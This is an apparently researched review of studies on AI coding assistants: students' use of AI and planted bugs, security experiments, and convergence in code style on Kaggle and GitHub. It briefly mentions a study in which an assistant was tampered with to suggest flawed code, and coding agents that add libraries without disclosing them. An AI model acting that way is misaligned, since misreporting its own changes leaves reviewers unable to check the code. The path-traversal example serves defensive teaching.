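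Students don't necessarily copy more as they get used to AI. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming*, followed three successive classes at a Japanese university. The share of students who said they actively used AI before the course rose from 36.8% in 2023 to 91.7% in 2025. Over the same period, requests to write code fell from 42.7% to 17.3% of prompts to the course's chatbot. Requests to check code rose from 8.0% to 23.3%, and requests to explain error messages from 6.7% to 36.2%. But the logs covered only the course's chatbot, so students might have got code from another tool and brought it there for checking.

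Course rules may also affect how much students copy. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes a beginners' course that permitted AI but interviewed students about their code. Almost all the students used AI for part of each assignment, but only 27 of the 92 surveyed said it had written code for them. Keystroke records showed more pasting than in earlier semesters, when the course had banned AI, though some of the pasted text may have come from elsewhere, including the students' own files.

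### Planting bugs in correct code

Current models solve most beginners' exercises, so students who never read the generated code can usually still submit working solutions. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) added bugs to the generated code to give students a reason to read it. They tested this in a graded take-home assignment for a C programming course at the University of Auckland in 2025, and 917 of the 1,037 enrolled students took part.

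The students described a program in ordinary language, and GPT-4o-mini wrote it. The system ran the code against hidden tests before showing it to them. If the code failed, students saw it unchanged, with what Pădurean and colleagues call a natural bug. These bugs often arose because the student had described the task wrongly or left something out.

If the code passed the tests, the system asked the same model to introduce errors. The model produced five versions, and the system showed the student the first one that compiled but failed the tests. For about 14% of the working programs, none of the five met both conditions, so the student received the correct program.

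Most planted bugs were tiny. In a program that counted negative numbers, the model might change `count++`, which adds one, to `count += 2`, which counts every negative number twice. In another program, it changed `i < rows` to `i <= rows`, so the loop ran one extra time.

The system tried to plant a new bug whenever the model produced working code, so students generally couldn't finish by prompting alone and had to edit the program themselves. Pădurean and colleagues warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read its code carefully. The screen showed which tests had failed, but not whether the bug was natural or planted.

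### How students responded to the bugs

When the first code students saw contained a planted bug, 68% edited the code and 31% sent a new prompt. When it contained a natural bug, 45% edited the code and 52% sent a new prompt. This makes sense, because a wrong symbol is quicker to correct by hand, while a wrong description needs to be reworded.

Edits to planted bugs were also smaller than edits to natural ones. Pădurean and colleagues measured them by Levenshtein distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one version into the other. The median was 4 for a first planted bug and 24 for a first natural one. Changing `count += 2` back to `count++` takes four such steps.

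Students succeeded immediately after 90% of first planted bugs, compared with 51% of first natural bugs. Students who edited the code counted as successful if it passed the tests before they sent another prompt, while those who sent a prompt counted as successful if the model's next answer would have passed had the system not planted another bug in it.

The published percentages let us separate success by editing from success by prompting. Of every 100 students whose first code had a planted bug, about 62 repaired it by editing. Another 28 sent a new prompt that produced working code, which the system then usually damaged. So the 90% overstates how often students repaired a planted bug themselves on the first try. For natural bugs, about 29 in 100 succeeded by editing and 22 by prompting.

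Even among students who chose to edit, 92% fixed a first planted bug, compared with 63% for a first natural one. Pădurean and colleagues caution against concluding that planted bugs are easier in general, since the system only planted them in programs that already worked. Students who described the task well got working code and therefore a planted bug, while those who described it badly got a natural one, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the students.

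The tasks also differed. On the hardest, adding binary numbers, 93% of first answers had a natural bug. The difference in success rates held within each of the other four tasks, but the difference in whether students edited or prompted was clear in only two.

No class worked without planted bugs for comparison, so there is no way to tell whether the bugs and test results made students inspect code more carefully. Students also knew from the failed tests that something was wrong, so the assignment measured whether they could find and repair a known fault, not whether they would have noticed one in code that seemed to work.

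Students edited the code 68% of the time when they met their first planted bug, and 49% of the time across all planted bugs, including those that appeared later in an attempt. There is therefore no clear sign that they became more willing to edit as they went on. The lower figure doesn't prove that they lost interest in inspecting code, because students who fixed their first bug were finished with that task, while those who kept sending prompts encountered more bugs and made up more of the later total.

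Afterwards, about 52% of students agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix, and about 64% said they understood their own code better than AI code. In written answers, many said the exercise had given them practice in reading and debugging code, but the question had asked what benefits the deliberate mistakes offered, which invited favourable answers. A fairer test would give half of a class planted bugs for several weeks, then give everyone faulty code with no failed tests to reveal the faults. If the method works, the students who had practised on planted bugs should leave fewer faults in the code they submit.

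### From students to professionals

The percentages from these classrooms probably don't apply to professional developers. The students worked on small programs they would never have to maintain, and they could submit wrong answers without harm. Developers know their codebase and may have to maintain the code they accept. In a controlled experiment by Becker and colleagues, cited in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), software developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code generations from Cursor, an AI-based code editor. That is far below the copying rate at Purdue, but the developers were using an early tool on different work, so professional judgement alone can't explain the gap. In the JavaScript experiment, where everyone had the same small tasks, expertise made no detectable difference to adoption.

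The incentive to replace code rather than repair it is more likely to carry over to professionals. Pasting in a new version takes seconds, while finding the fault in the old one can take an hour, and deadlines make the faster option more attractive. Replacing code is also sensible when good tests exist and the new version passes them. The Hamburg students had good tests, but they kept taking replacements from a model that was wrong more than 90% of the time on the first problem.

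Professionals should be at least as good as first-year students at correcting `<=` to `<` once a test has failed. It is harder for them to notice faults that no test catches. A teacher can write hidden tests for an exercise because they already know the right answer. Nobody has a complete set of tests for a new feature, and a missing security check may not cause any existing test to fail. Kaufman and Murali's programmers, who had no failed test to alert them, missed about half of the incorrect assertions.

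To help measure this kind of noticing at work, a company could plant bugs in some AI-written changes and count how many its reviewers catch. It would need to record every bug and remove them all before release.

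## Security experiments with AI assistants

Security flaws are hard to notice because a program can do everything its user asked and still let an attacker in. Two experiments from 2022 tested whether AI assistance makes such flaws more common, with different results. Both used versions of Codex, which is now outdated, so they are weak evidence about current tools. But they shaped later research, especially on whether people are too confident in the security of code they wrote with AI.

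### Five short tasks

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people up to two hours to solve a series of security-related problems. Two thirds were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. Thirty-three participants, chosen at random, had an assistant that ran the model codex-davinci-002, and the other 14 worked without AI. Everyone could search the web.

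| Task | Secure, with AI | Secure, without AI | Insecure, with AI | Insecure, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

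The remaining answers had lesser flaws or were impossible to classify, often because the code didn't run.

People with the assistant gave fewer secure answers on four of the five tasks, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and controlled for experience, access to AI roughly halved the odds of a secure answer (p = 0.056). The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was about 0.28 to 1.02, which just includes 1, or no effect.

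The results for individual tasks have their own problems. On message signing, similar shares of the two groups used a weak source of randomness (61% with AI, 64% without). The assisted group had fewer secure answers mainly because more of its answers could not be classified. On the database task, Perry and colleagues report a significant difference in SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip database commands into ordinary input. The control group's rate is 7% in their text but 21% in their table. The published p value of 0.041 fits the 7% figure, and with 21% it would be about 0.3. The difference is clearest on encryption (p = 0.017), because many people with the assistant submitted trivial ciphers, such as replacing each letter with another.

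Participants also rated how far they agreed that they had solved each task securely. On every task, the assisted group's average rating was higher than the control group's. This is the source of the often-repeated finding that AI makes people write worse code and feel better about it, but some of the examples behind it involve very few people. Participants who wrote insecure encryption gave an average rating of 3.5 with AI and 2.0 without, but there were only two such participants in the control group.

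### A path check that looks right

The file task asked for a function that opens a file but refuses anything outside the folder `/safedir`. One participant asked the assistant for this and accepted code that worked roughly as follows:

```python
def open_file(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

In a quick test, the function correctly opens `/safedir/notes.txt` and refuses `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists user accounts. But it also opens `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, which leads to the same system file because `..` means "go up one folder" in a file path. This path passes the check because it starts with `/safedir`. A symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, could also get around the check. The function accepts `/safedir-private/notes.txt` too, because that folder's name starts with the same characters.

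A safer version works out where the path really leads before checking it:

```python
import os

def open_file(path):
    real = os.path.realpath(path)
    if os.path.commonpath([real, "/safedir"]) != "/safedir":
        return None
    return open(real)
```

Here `realpath` resolves the `..` steps and follows links, and `commonpath` compares whole folder names instead of characters.

Every line of the first version is sensible, but the code leaves out a necessary step. Half of the control group, who worked without AI, also wrote insecure code for this task. Those who got it right tended to know about resolving paths already or to learn about it while searching the web. Perry and colleagues suspect that people with an assistant searched the web less.

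### What separated secure from insecure answers

Perry and colleagues compared each person's final answer with the most similar code the assistant had given them. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from the assistant's code. Insecure answers ranged from near copies to heavily changed versions.

The 87% combines adapting the assistant's code with rejecting it, since a participant who ignored the assistant and wrote everything by hand would also end up far from its output. People who know more about security are also more likely to see what needs changing, so the figure does not show that editing itself makes AI code safer. On the database task, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 7% for those with it.

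Reworking the prompt has the same ambiguity. Participants sent an average of 4.6 prompts per task, and nearly half of their revisions changed the type of prompt, for example by adding a helper function for the assistant to build on. Participants with secure answers more often supplied their own code this way. Those who used the assistant's output often fed its last answer back as the next prompt, but this was much less common among those whose answers were secure. Reusing answers this way can carry a bad early choice, such as an unsafe library, through every later version.

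Participants could adjust the model's temperature, a setting that controls how varied its output is. On the encryption task, 20% of those who changed it gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who left it alone. Higher temperatures may have produced better code, but Perry and colleagues note that people comfortable with programming tools may both adjust settings and write safer programs. Only 1% of prompts mentioned security.

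### Where the bugs came from in C

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C. The students had to complete 11 functions for tasks such as adding an item or saving the list to a file. As they typed, half of them saw suggestions in the editor from code-cushman-001, a less powerful Codex model.

Three of the researchers read the submissions together without knowing which group each came from. They classified the flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and counted a flaw as severe if it was on the catalogue's list of the 25 most dangerous. In functions that passed the basic tests, the assisted group had 22% fewer severe flaws per line on average.

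Sandoval and colleagues used a non-inferiority test and did not conclude that AI made the code safer. The test is used in medical trials to check whether a treatment's side effects stay within a tolerable margin, which here was a flaw rate 10% above the control group's. They could rule out a higher rate than that for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06).

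Other ways of counting are less favourable to the assistant. Assisted students had 2.21 severe flaws per compiling function, compared with 2.09 in the control group. They also got more functions to compile, so they had 451 severe flaws in total, against 290. The rate per line is useful for comparing two programs of the same size, but the total may matter more to a company whose developers now produce more code.

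The editor recorded which suggestions students accepted, so Sandoval and colleagues could trace the sources of 564 flaws in the assisted group's code. Students had written 63% of the flaws themselves, and 36% came from accepted suggestions. In slightly under half of those cases, students had left the suggestion unchanged. Students had written 60% of the code, so the AI's lines were about as likely to contain a flaw as their own.

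Flaws could pass back and forth between the students and the model, which blurs that division. One common mistake was to store the memory address of an item's name instead of a copy of the name. If the program later frees that memory, the list points to whatever has replaced it. Of the 24 students who made this mistake, 17 had first received it in a suggestion. The other seven had it in their own file first, and the model then suggested it to five of them. One student received 20 suggestions containing the mistake, accepted ten and submitted a program with five instances of it.

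Sandoval and colleagues didn't ask students how secure they thought their code was, so their experiment doesn't test Perry's finding about confidence.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The tasks are a more likely reason for the difference than the participants, who were mostly students in both studies. Perry's Python and JavaScript tasks each depended on one or two pieces of security knowledge, such as how to resolve a path, and an assistant whose suggestions got these wrong could lead many people into the same error. In Sandoval's C program, students had to check for invalid memory addresses in nearly every function, and they often forgot, with or without the assistant. When unaided programmers make that many mistakes, an assistant that makes them just as often doesn't change the results much.

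Perry's own C task fits this explanation only loosely. The task showed no clear harm from AI, but the assistant had little chance to cause any, because it kept answering in JavaScript or Go and participants never used its output directly.

The experiments also measured security differently. Perry and colleagues gave each answer one overall grade, so a single serious mistake was enough for it to be graded insecure. Sandoval and colleagues averaged over many flaws and divided by code length, which favours longer code if its flaws don't increase in proportion. How participants received code may also have mattered. Perry's asked for a solution in a separate window and pasted it in, while Sandoval's saw short completions as they wrote their own code.

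The results also conflict less than the headlines suggest. Perry's pooled estimate is compatible with almost no effect, and Sandoval's test does not rule out a small harmful effect.

### Experiments with newer assistants

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent experiments, assigned 159 freelance and other developers to use the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. Each developer wrote the registration, login and link-management functions of a small website in Python. Each working solution earned one point for each of five common vulnerabilities it avoided.

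| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average security score (out of 5) | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Average self-rated security (out of 7) | 5.23 | 5.41 | 5.48 |

The differences in security scores were not statistically significant, but they point in the opposite direction from Perry's. Gemini seems to have helped most with familiar problems such as insecure password storage, which fell from 40% of solutions without AI to about 19% with it. But more than 90% of solutions in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send an unintended request. Only four participants mentioned guarding against this attack, so perhaps few knew to ask Gemini for protection against it.

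All three groups were overconfident. They avoided about two of the five vulnerabilities but rated their code's security above 5 out of 7. The Gemini users were slightly more confident than the control group, but their code was also slightly more secure, so the experiment provides no evidence that AI increased overconfidence.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues tested 44 professional developers on two Java tasks: setting up an encrypted connection and getting permission to read a user's Gmail inbox. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4o, and the other without AI. On the Gmail task, 91% of developers produced working code with Copilot, compared with 45% without AI.

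Mousavi and colleagues told all the developers that security counted, but none of the solutions that they checked was fully secure, with or without Copilot. The published percentages imply that developers believed they had solved the task securely for 31 of 44 solutions with Copilot and the same number without it. They were more confident with Copilot on the Gmail task and less confident with it on the connection task. Developers explicitly judged their code insecure three times with Copilot and eight times without, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

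These results support a narrower claim than Perry's: developers overestimate the security of their code with or without an AI assistant. It is still uncertain whether the assistant makes them overestimate it more. Mousavi's tasks were also poorly suited to answering that question, because when every solution is insecure, nobody's confidence can be justified.

Researchers can study over-reliance more directly by controlling what the AI suggests, much as the Auckland course did with planted bugs. Jost and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Oh and colleagues in which 30 professionals were more likely to write insecure code when someone had tampered with their assistant to make it suggest flawed code. Such experiments show that people will accept insecure suggestions, but they don't measure how often an ordinary assistant makes them.

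Asking an AI assistant to make code more secure can help. Mousavi and colleagues returned to the developers' saved chats and asked Copilot to improve the code using security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard, but only 42% of cases where the program didn't check that it was connected to the right server. On the Gmail task, it missed several flaws completely. Only two developers had deliberately raised security in their own prompts.

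The same omission appears with newer tools. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers and watched them work with Gemini 2.5 Pro through a command-line tool. None put security requirements in their first prompt, including some who had just described the relevant risks in the interview. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the developers would have thought of security sooner when writing the code themselves.

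Better models could make the same confidence more justified, but working code still isn't reliably secure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, cites one benchmark in which attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked correctly. In another benchmark, most of the working solutions from coding agents were insecure, even when the request included hints about vulnerabilities.

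General scepticism about AI may not protect people either. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of developers in which 46% distrusted AI output and 33% trusted it. Jost's participants rated their trust in Gemini to write secure code at just over 4 out of 7, well below the ratings they gave their own finished programs. They may have believed that their checking had removed the risk.

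This question has not been tested enough with current tools. GPT-4o and the Gemini versions in Jost's experiment are well behind the models that developers use at the end of 2026, and both controlled experiments tested assistants on short tasks, not agents that change whole projects. Recruiting participants is one obstacle, as *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026) points out. Recruiters for Jost's experiment invited 2,138 people to get 159 participants. Records of real agent sessions are easier to collect and can show how often vulnerabilities get into code, but they rarely include what the developer believed about the code's security.

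## Kaggle code that converges in wording but not in method

An insecure suggestion does more harm if thousands of developers accept it, so it matters whether AI makes different people's code more alike. Experiments with a few dozen participants are poorly suited to measuring this. Burtch instead studied public code from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Entrants in a contest get the same data and compete to write the program that makes the best predictions. Differences between their programs therefore come mostly from their own choices.

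Burtch collected 61,565 public Python submissions by 28,926 people to 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026, and looked for changes after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The submissions became more alike in wording, which includes names and standard phrases of code, but showed no clear sign of becoming more alike in method, the approach to the problem.

### The rise of seed 42

Machine-learning programs use random numbers, for example to decide which rows of data to train on and which to hold back for testing. A number called the random seed determines which random numbers a program gets, so other people can reproduce a result by using the same seed. The seed can affect a model's score, but programmers generally treat the choice as arbitrary. Many picked 42 long before ChatGPT because of a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which 42 is the answer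 to the ultimate question of life.

By May 2026, 91.9% of the Kaggle submissions that set a seed used 42 at least once. Burtch fitted a regression in which both the level of this share and its monthly trend could change when ChatGPT came out. With months counted from the release, the estimates give these two lines:

- Before: 42.36 + 0.315 × months
- After: 42.53 + (0.315 + 0.918) × months

The monthly rise nearly quadrupled after the release, from 0.315 to 1.233 percentage points. Burtch writes that it roughly tripled to 0.92, but 0.918 is the amount added to the old trend of 0.315. The share in May 2026, about 42 months after the release, was 91.9%, which supports the larger figure. A rise of 1.233 points a month would have brought the share to about 94%, compared with about 81% at 0.918 points a month and about 56% if the old trend had continued.

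The same thing happened on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In a sample of machine-learning projects there, more than 70% of the files that set a seed used 42 by early 2026.

### Separating wording from method

A shared seed is weak evidence that people solve problems in the same way, so Burtch compared whole programs, using TF-IDF to measure similarity in wording and embeddings to measure similarity in method. TF-IDF counted single code tokens and pairs of neighbouring tokens. The embeddings came from voyage-code-3, a commercial model designed for searching code. Before using either measure, Burtch deleted all comments and replaced every seed with the same placeholder, so that the spread of 42 couldn't by itself make the programs look more alike.

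In Burtch's test on artificial programs, programs that used the same method but different names were 0.03 apart on average with embeddings and 0.75 apart with TF-IDF. Programs that used different methods but the same names were 0.27 apart with embeddings and 0.10 apart with TF-IDF.

For the real contests, Burtch kept each person's last submission before the deadline and calculated the average distance between entries in the same contest. This was possible for 252 contests with at least 20 participants. Burtch excluded copies made with Kaggle's copying feature.

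Average distance can miss some kinds of convergence, so Burtch also calculated effective rank, which estimates how many independent ways the entries in a contest differ. If entries differ in two ways that each account for half of the variation, the effective rank is 2. If one accounts for 90% and the other for 10%, it is only about 1.4. The formula is exp(−Σ p log p), where each p is the share of variation that one of these differences accounts for. Larger groups tend to have higher scores, so Burtch used random samples of 50 entries from each of the 205 contests that were big enough.

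The table shows how the monthly trend in each measure changed after ChatGPT's release, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Negative numbers mean entries became more alike relative to the earlier trend.

| | Wording (TF-IDF) | Method (embeddings) |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | −0.0017 (−0.0029 to −0.0005) | −0.0007 (−0.0021 to 0.0006) |
| Effective rank | −0.160 (−0.239 to −0.081) | 0.044 (−0.019 to 0.106) |

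A fall of 0.0017 a month adds up to about 0.07 over the 43 months to mid-2026, or roughly 9% of the earlier average distance in wording, which had been steady at around 0.78. The total fall is about as large as the standard deviation between contests, so it is noticeable, but the programs are still far from identical. The interval is wide, and the total could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.12.

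The result for method is less certain than the headline suggests. The interval for average distance includes −0.0017, so on this measure alone, method could have converged as fast as wording. Two other results give better support for a difference. With another embedding model, from Cohere, the estimated change in distance was 0.0003 a month, with an interval from −0.0011 to 0.0018, which excludes a fall as fast as the one in wording. For effective rank, even the lower end of the interval for method is a loss of less than one direction out of about 25 by mid-2026, while the estimate for wording is a loss of about seven out of 33 compared with the earlier trend.

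### Which parts of the code became more alike

Burtch then split the wording into components and measured each one. Library names and variable names converged fastest, at about 0.003 a month, followed by function calls and the names of function settings. The convergence in function calls came from routine jobs such as loading, rearranging and plotting data. Calls to machine-learning algorithms did not converge significantly (p = 0.43).

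Library names don't fit neatly under either wording or method. Many libraries do routine work, but choosing one that specializes in neural networks, for example, partly determines the method.

The convergence was strongest among submissions whose wording was already conventional and weakest among the most unusual ones. People with a distinctive coding style apparently kept it, or at least some people still wrote distinctive programs.

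### Newcomers, veterans and AI-style comments

An influx of beginners who relied on AI could have made the average submission more conventional even if nobody else changed how they worked. To check this, Burtch took people who had submitted code before ChatGPT and compared their later submissions with their own earlier ones. By the first half of 2026, their average distance from other entrants had fallen by 0.032 in wording (p = 0.04) and 0.002 in method (p = 0.92), so newcomers can't explain the whole change. Newcomers may also have contributed, since the fall for veterans is less than half of the overall 0.07, although the two figures use different baselines.

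None of this shows that the entrants used AI. For more direct evidence, Burtch trained a classifier to distinguish comments people wrote before ChatGPT from comments four language models wrote when asked to solve the same contests. On ten contests left out of training, it labelled 1.7% of the human submissions and 87% to 96% of the models' solutions as AI-written. The share of Kaggle submissions with this label rose from about 1% to about 17% by mid-2026. That is probably far below the true share of people using AI, since anyone can delete or rewrite a comment.

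Submissions with more AI-like comments were more likely to use seed 42, even when Burtch compared submissions by the same person and adjusted for the contest. The highest possible comment score was associated with a rate of using 42 that was 12.5 percentage points higher than at the lowest score. Taken at face value, this explains very little of the increase in the use of 42. If another 16% of submissions moved from the lowest score to the highest, the use of 42 would rise by only about 2 points, but it ended up 36 points above its earlier trend. The classifier may miss most AI use, or people may also have picked up 42 from one another.

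The comparison between contests gives some evidence that method converges too. In contests where the share of AI-labelled submissions was 10 percentage points higher, average distance was 0.017 lower in wording (p < 0.001) and 0.009 lower in method (p = 0.028). The association with method remained after Burtch adjusted for similarity in wording, but effective rank showed no significant association with method (p = 0.147). Burtch adjusted for each contest's objective, size, prize and host but doesn't list its date among the adjustments, so other changes over the years could have contributed to both associations.

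### Choices that people leave to the model

Burtch attributes this to people deciding some things themselves and leaving others to the model. For example, someone who asks an assistant to "train a random forest on this data and plot the errors" has chosen the learning algorithm, a random forest. The request doesn't specify the seed, variable names or plotting functions, so the model makes its usual choices. Choices that many people leave to the same few models will converge, while those they make themselves will stay diverse.

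Most of the component results fit this account, but the numbers that people pass to functions may be an exception. They include settings such as how fast a model should learn, which an assistant will readily fill in, but they showed no convergence. Contestants may adjust them afterwards to improve their scores, which would preserve the variety. Burtch also didn't see the prompts, so we can only guess which choices people specified.

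Models seem to use certain methods more often when people don't specify one. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4's correct solutions to coding problems covered a narrower range of algorithms than human solutions. Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, asked 24 models for 50 solutions to each of 1,000 contest problems and estimated the number of distinct algorithms with a formula similar to the one for effective rank. The human solutions scored 14.3 on average, and the most varied model's scored 4.8, even though each model had about twice as many attempts as there were human solutions. Asking a model to make each solution different from its earlier ones helped, but the best strategy they tried reached only about 70% of the human score. Using several models was no substitute, because they tended to use the same popular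 approaches.

If programmers also let the AI choose the method, their methods would probably converge too. In a laboratory experiment, AI-assisted programmers did converge on the same algorithms. Such delegation may be unusually rare on Kaggle, because a contestant who submits the same approach as everyone else is unlikely to win. Burtch expects methods to converge more in routine work, where a developer may want a bug fixed and not care how.

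Kaggle has no comparable group of contestants without access to AI, so a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other changes after 2022 were partly responsible. New libraries and popular tutorials, for example, can also spread standard code. The starting date is somewhat arbitrary too, since GitHub Copilot was available in preview from June 2021. Burtch did rule out some alternatives, as the results held after adjusting for the contests' topics and objectives, and copying through Kaggle's own feature didn't increase in a way that could explain them.

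Another problem is that contestants choose whether to make their code public. Someone with an original idea has a reason to keep it private until the deadline, so public submissions may understate the variety of methods. This wouldn't distort the trend if contestants were equally secretive throughout, and they may have been, since the share who published code didn't change significantly after ChatGPT's release.

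### Naming styles on GitHub

Kaggle is a small, competitive part of programming, but naming has also changed elsewhere. In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 22,074 GitHub projects linked to research papers. In the Python projects, the share of function names in snake_case, which joins words with underscores as in `max_length`, rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Language models use this style more than the human programmers in the study's comparison did. They also tend to use longer names, and function names on GitHub grew longer over the same period.

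Xu and colleagues describe this as evidence that language models affect real-world programming style, but they acknowledge that some of the trends began before these models spread. They didn't measure how much of the code came from AI, and the trends were less clear in C and C++. A shift towards one style also isn't necessarily convergence, because a group that goes from 41% to 50% snake_case has become more evenly divided between that style and all others.

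Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, measured convergence directly. They described each project's names with 27 features, such as average length and the share of names in each style, and calculated the average distance between projects created in the same quarter. For Python, this distance fell 19.7%, from 1.389 in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.115 in the third quarter of 2025. In the other five languages, the most recent projects also varied less than those shortly before them, but the declines started at different times and some followed earlier rises.

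They also compared projects whose change records mentioned tools such as Claude or Copilot with projects whose records didn't. Projects that mentioned AI used longer names and tended to follow their language's naming convention more closely. In Python, 80.2% of their function names used snake_case, compared with 73.2% in the other projects. In Java, where the convention is camelCase (as in `maxLength`), the figures were 85.6% and 77.8%. AI therefore seems to reinforce what is already common in each language, as it may have done with seed 42.

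Tamura and Tsugawa do not claim that AI caused these differences. A change record can mention ChatGPT because the program itself uses it, and many people who code with AI don't mention it at all. The dates are also approximate, because the researchers grouped projects by start date but analysed the code as downloaded, sometimes years later. Projects begun before ChatGPT could therefore contain AI-assisted edits, which would make them look more like recent ones and hide some of the change. Human influence also hadn't disappeared, since in five of the six languages, people who had worked together, directly or through shared collaborators, still named things more similarly than people further apart.

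In *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026) compared functions within each of 50 long-lived open-source projects from 2021 to 2026. They found no consistent increase in similarity, and in the Java projects it fell. This does not necessarily contradict the findings above, because two projects could become more like each other without either becoming more repetitive.

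The fall in Java may also be partly an artefact of pool size, because a function is more likely to have a close match in a larger pool. Marchezan and colleagues compared about a million functions for 2021, which had built up over the years, but about 100,000 new ones for 2024 and 90,000 for 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, when the pools were similar in size, there was no significant change in either language.

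### When many projects share a fault

Common conventions can make unfamiliar code easier to read, but the process that spreads them can also spread choices that affect how a program behaves. A participant in Perry and colleagues' study accepted a path check that looked right but let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. If a model gives that check to thousands of developers, each reviewer sees one plausible line in one project, and none sees how widespread the mistake is. Burtch argues that audits should therefore consider what happens when many people adopt the same recommendation, even if it looks acceptable in each case.

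Even the seed could create a shared blind spot. This common line of Python sets aside 20% of the data for testing:

```python
train, test = train_test_split(data, test_size=0.2, random_state=42)
```

Two people who split the same data with the same seed and library version hold back the same rows. If those rows happen to make a certain kind of model look better than it is, everyone who uses them to choose a model will be misled in the same way. With different seeds, their errors would be less alike.

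Kaggle offers some evidence that similar solutions fail together, although Burtch didn't test the effect of shared seeds. During a contest, a public leaderboard ranks entrants on one part of the test data, but the final ranking uses a hidden part. A program that fits the public part too closely will do worse on the hidden part. Across 129 contests, entrants' scores dropped more on the hidden part where the public code was more alike, and severe drops were about twice as common in the most uniform contests as in the others. Similarity in method predicted the drops slightly better than similarity in wording, but the two were too closely related to separate. The result may reflect the kinds of contest that produce uniform code, because most of the variation was between contests rather than over time.

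The evidence that models repeat security flaws is more direct. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) had six models build web applications, then checked the applications with automatic scanners. Each model tended to repeat its own weaknesses when the researchers reworded the request, and many of the same weaknesses appeared in quite different kinds of application. Not every scanner warning marks a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but the repetition suggests that the models produce these weaknesses systematically.

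Different models may also share some flaws, which would limit the protection that comes from using several. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini to write the same three office scripts. Of the 17 types of vulnerability found, nine appeared in code from all three models. Nine scripts is a small sample. The reviewer was another AI, Claude Code, which had been told to list at most five problems per script. It listed the maximum of 45, so the similar number of findings for each model may partly reflect the limit.

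Shared libraries create a related risk, since a flaw in one library affects every program that uses it. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for an experiment on coding agents, points out that an agent's preferences can put the same libraries into many codebases. Agents can also add a library without being asked, and if they don't disclose it, security reviewers may not know to check it.

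Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) argue in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* that review habits developed on human code may not suit AI-generated code, which has a different pattern of faults. They compared 787,562 human-written functions with versions that AI models wrote from the same descriptions. The AI versions were about half as long and more uniform in style, and their defects were more often simple, repeated ones such as unused inputs. In Python and Java, the AI versions also had more security warnings, and more severe ones, but in C the human code had more of the severe warnings.

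Repetition does help defenders in one way, because once someone has found a recurring flaw, a single scanning rule may detect it in thousands of projects, especially if the wording is similar too. Kordonsky and colleagues suggest that model developers and software companies test for recurring weaknesses whenever a model writes sensitive features such as logins, file uploads or payments. Such tests can catch a known flaw that the person reviewing the code has never seen.

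## A laboratory test of whether assisted programmers choose the same algorithms

Burtch could compare Kaggle code from before and after ChatGPT's release, but could not compare people with and without AI. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay, 2026) did so in a small experiment. On short algorithmic problems, people with an AI assistant used methods that were much more similar to one another's than people without one did. Burtch found little of this convergence on Kaggle. However, the experimental result is based on very few programs.

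### How the experiment worked

The participants were 20 students, all but one at graduate level, with 3 to 12 years of programming experience. Each solved two Python tasks with GitHub Copilot's chat window, which ran GPT-4.1, and two different tasks without AI. Half of them used Copilot first. Nobody could search the web. Saghi and colleagues suggested 15 minutes per task but let people take longer. They turned off Copilot's automatic completions because, in a pilot, these often supplied most of a solution before people had time to think.

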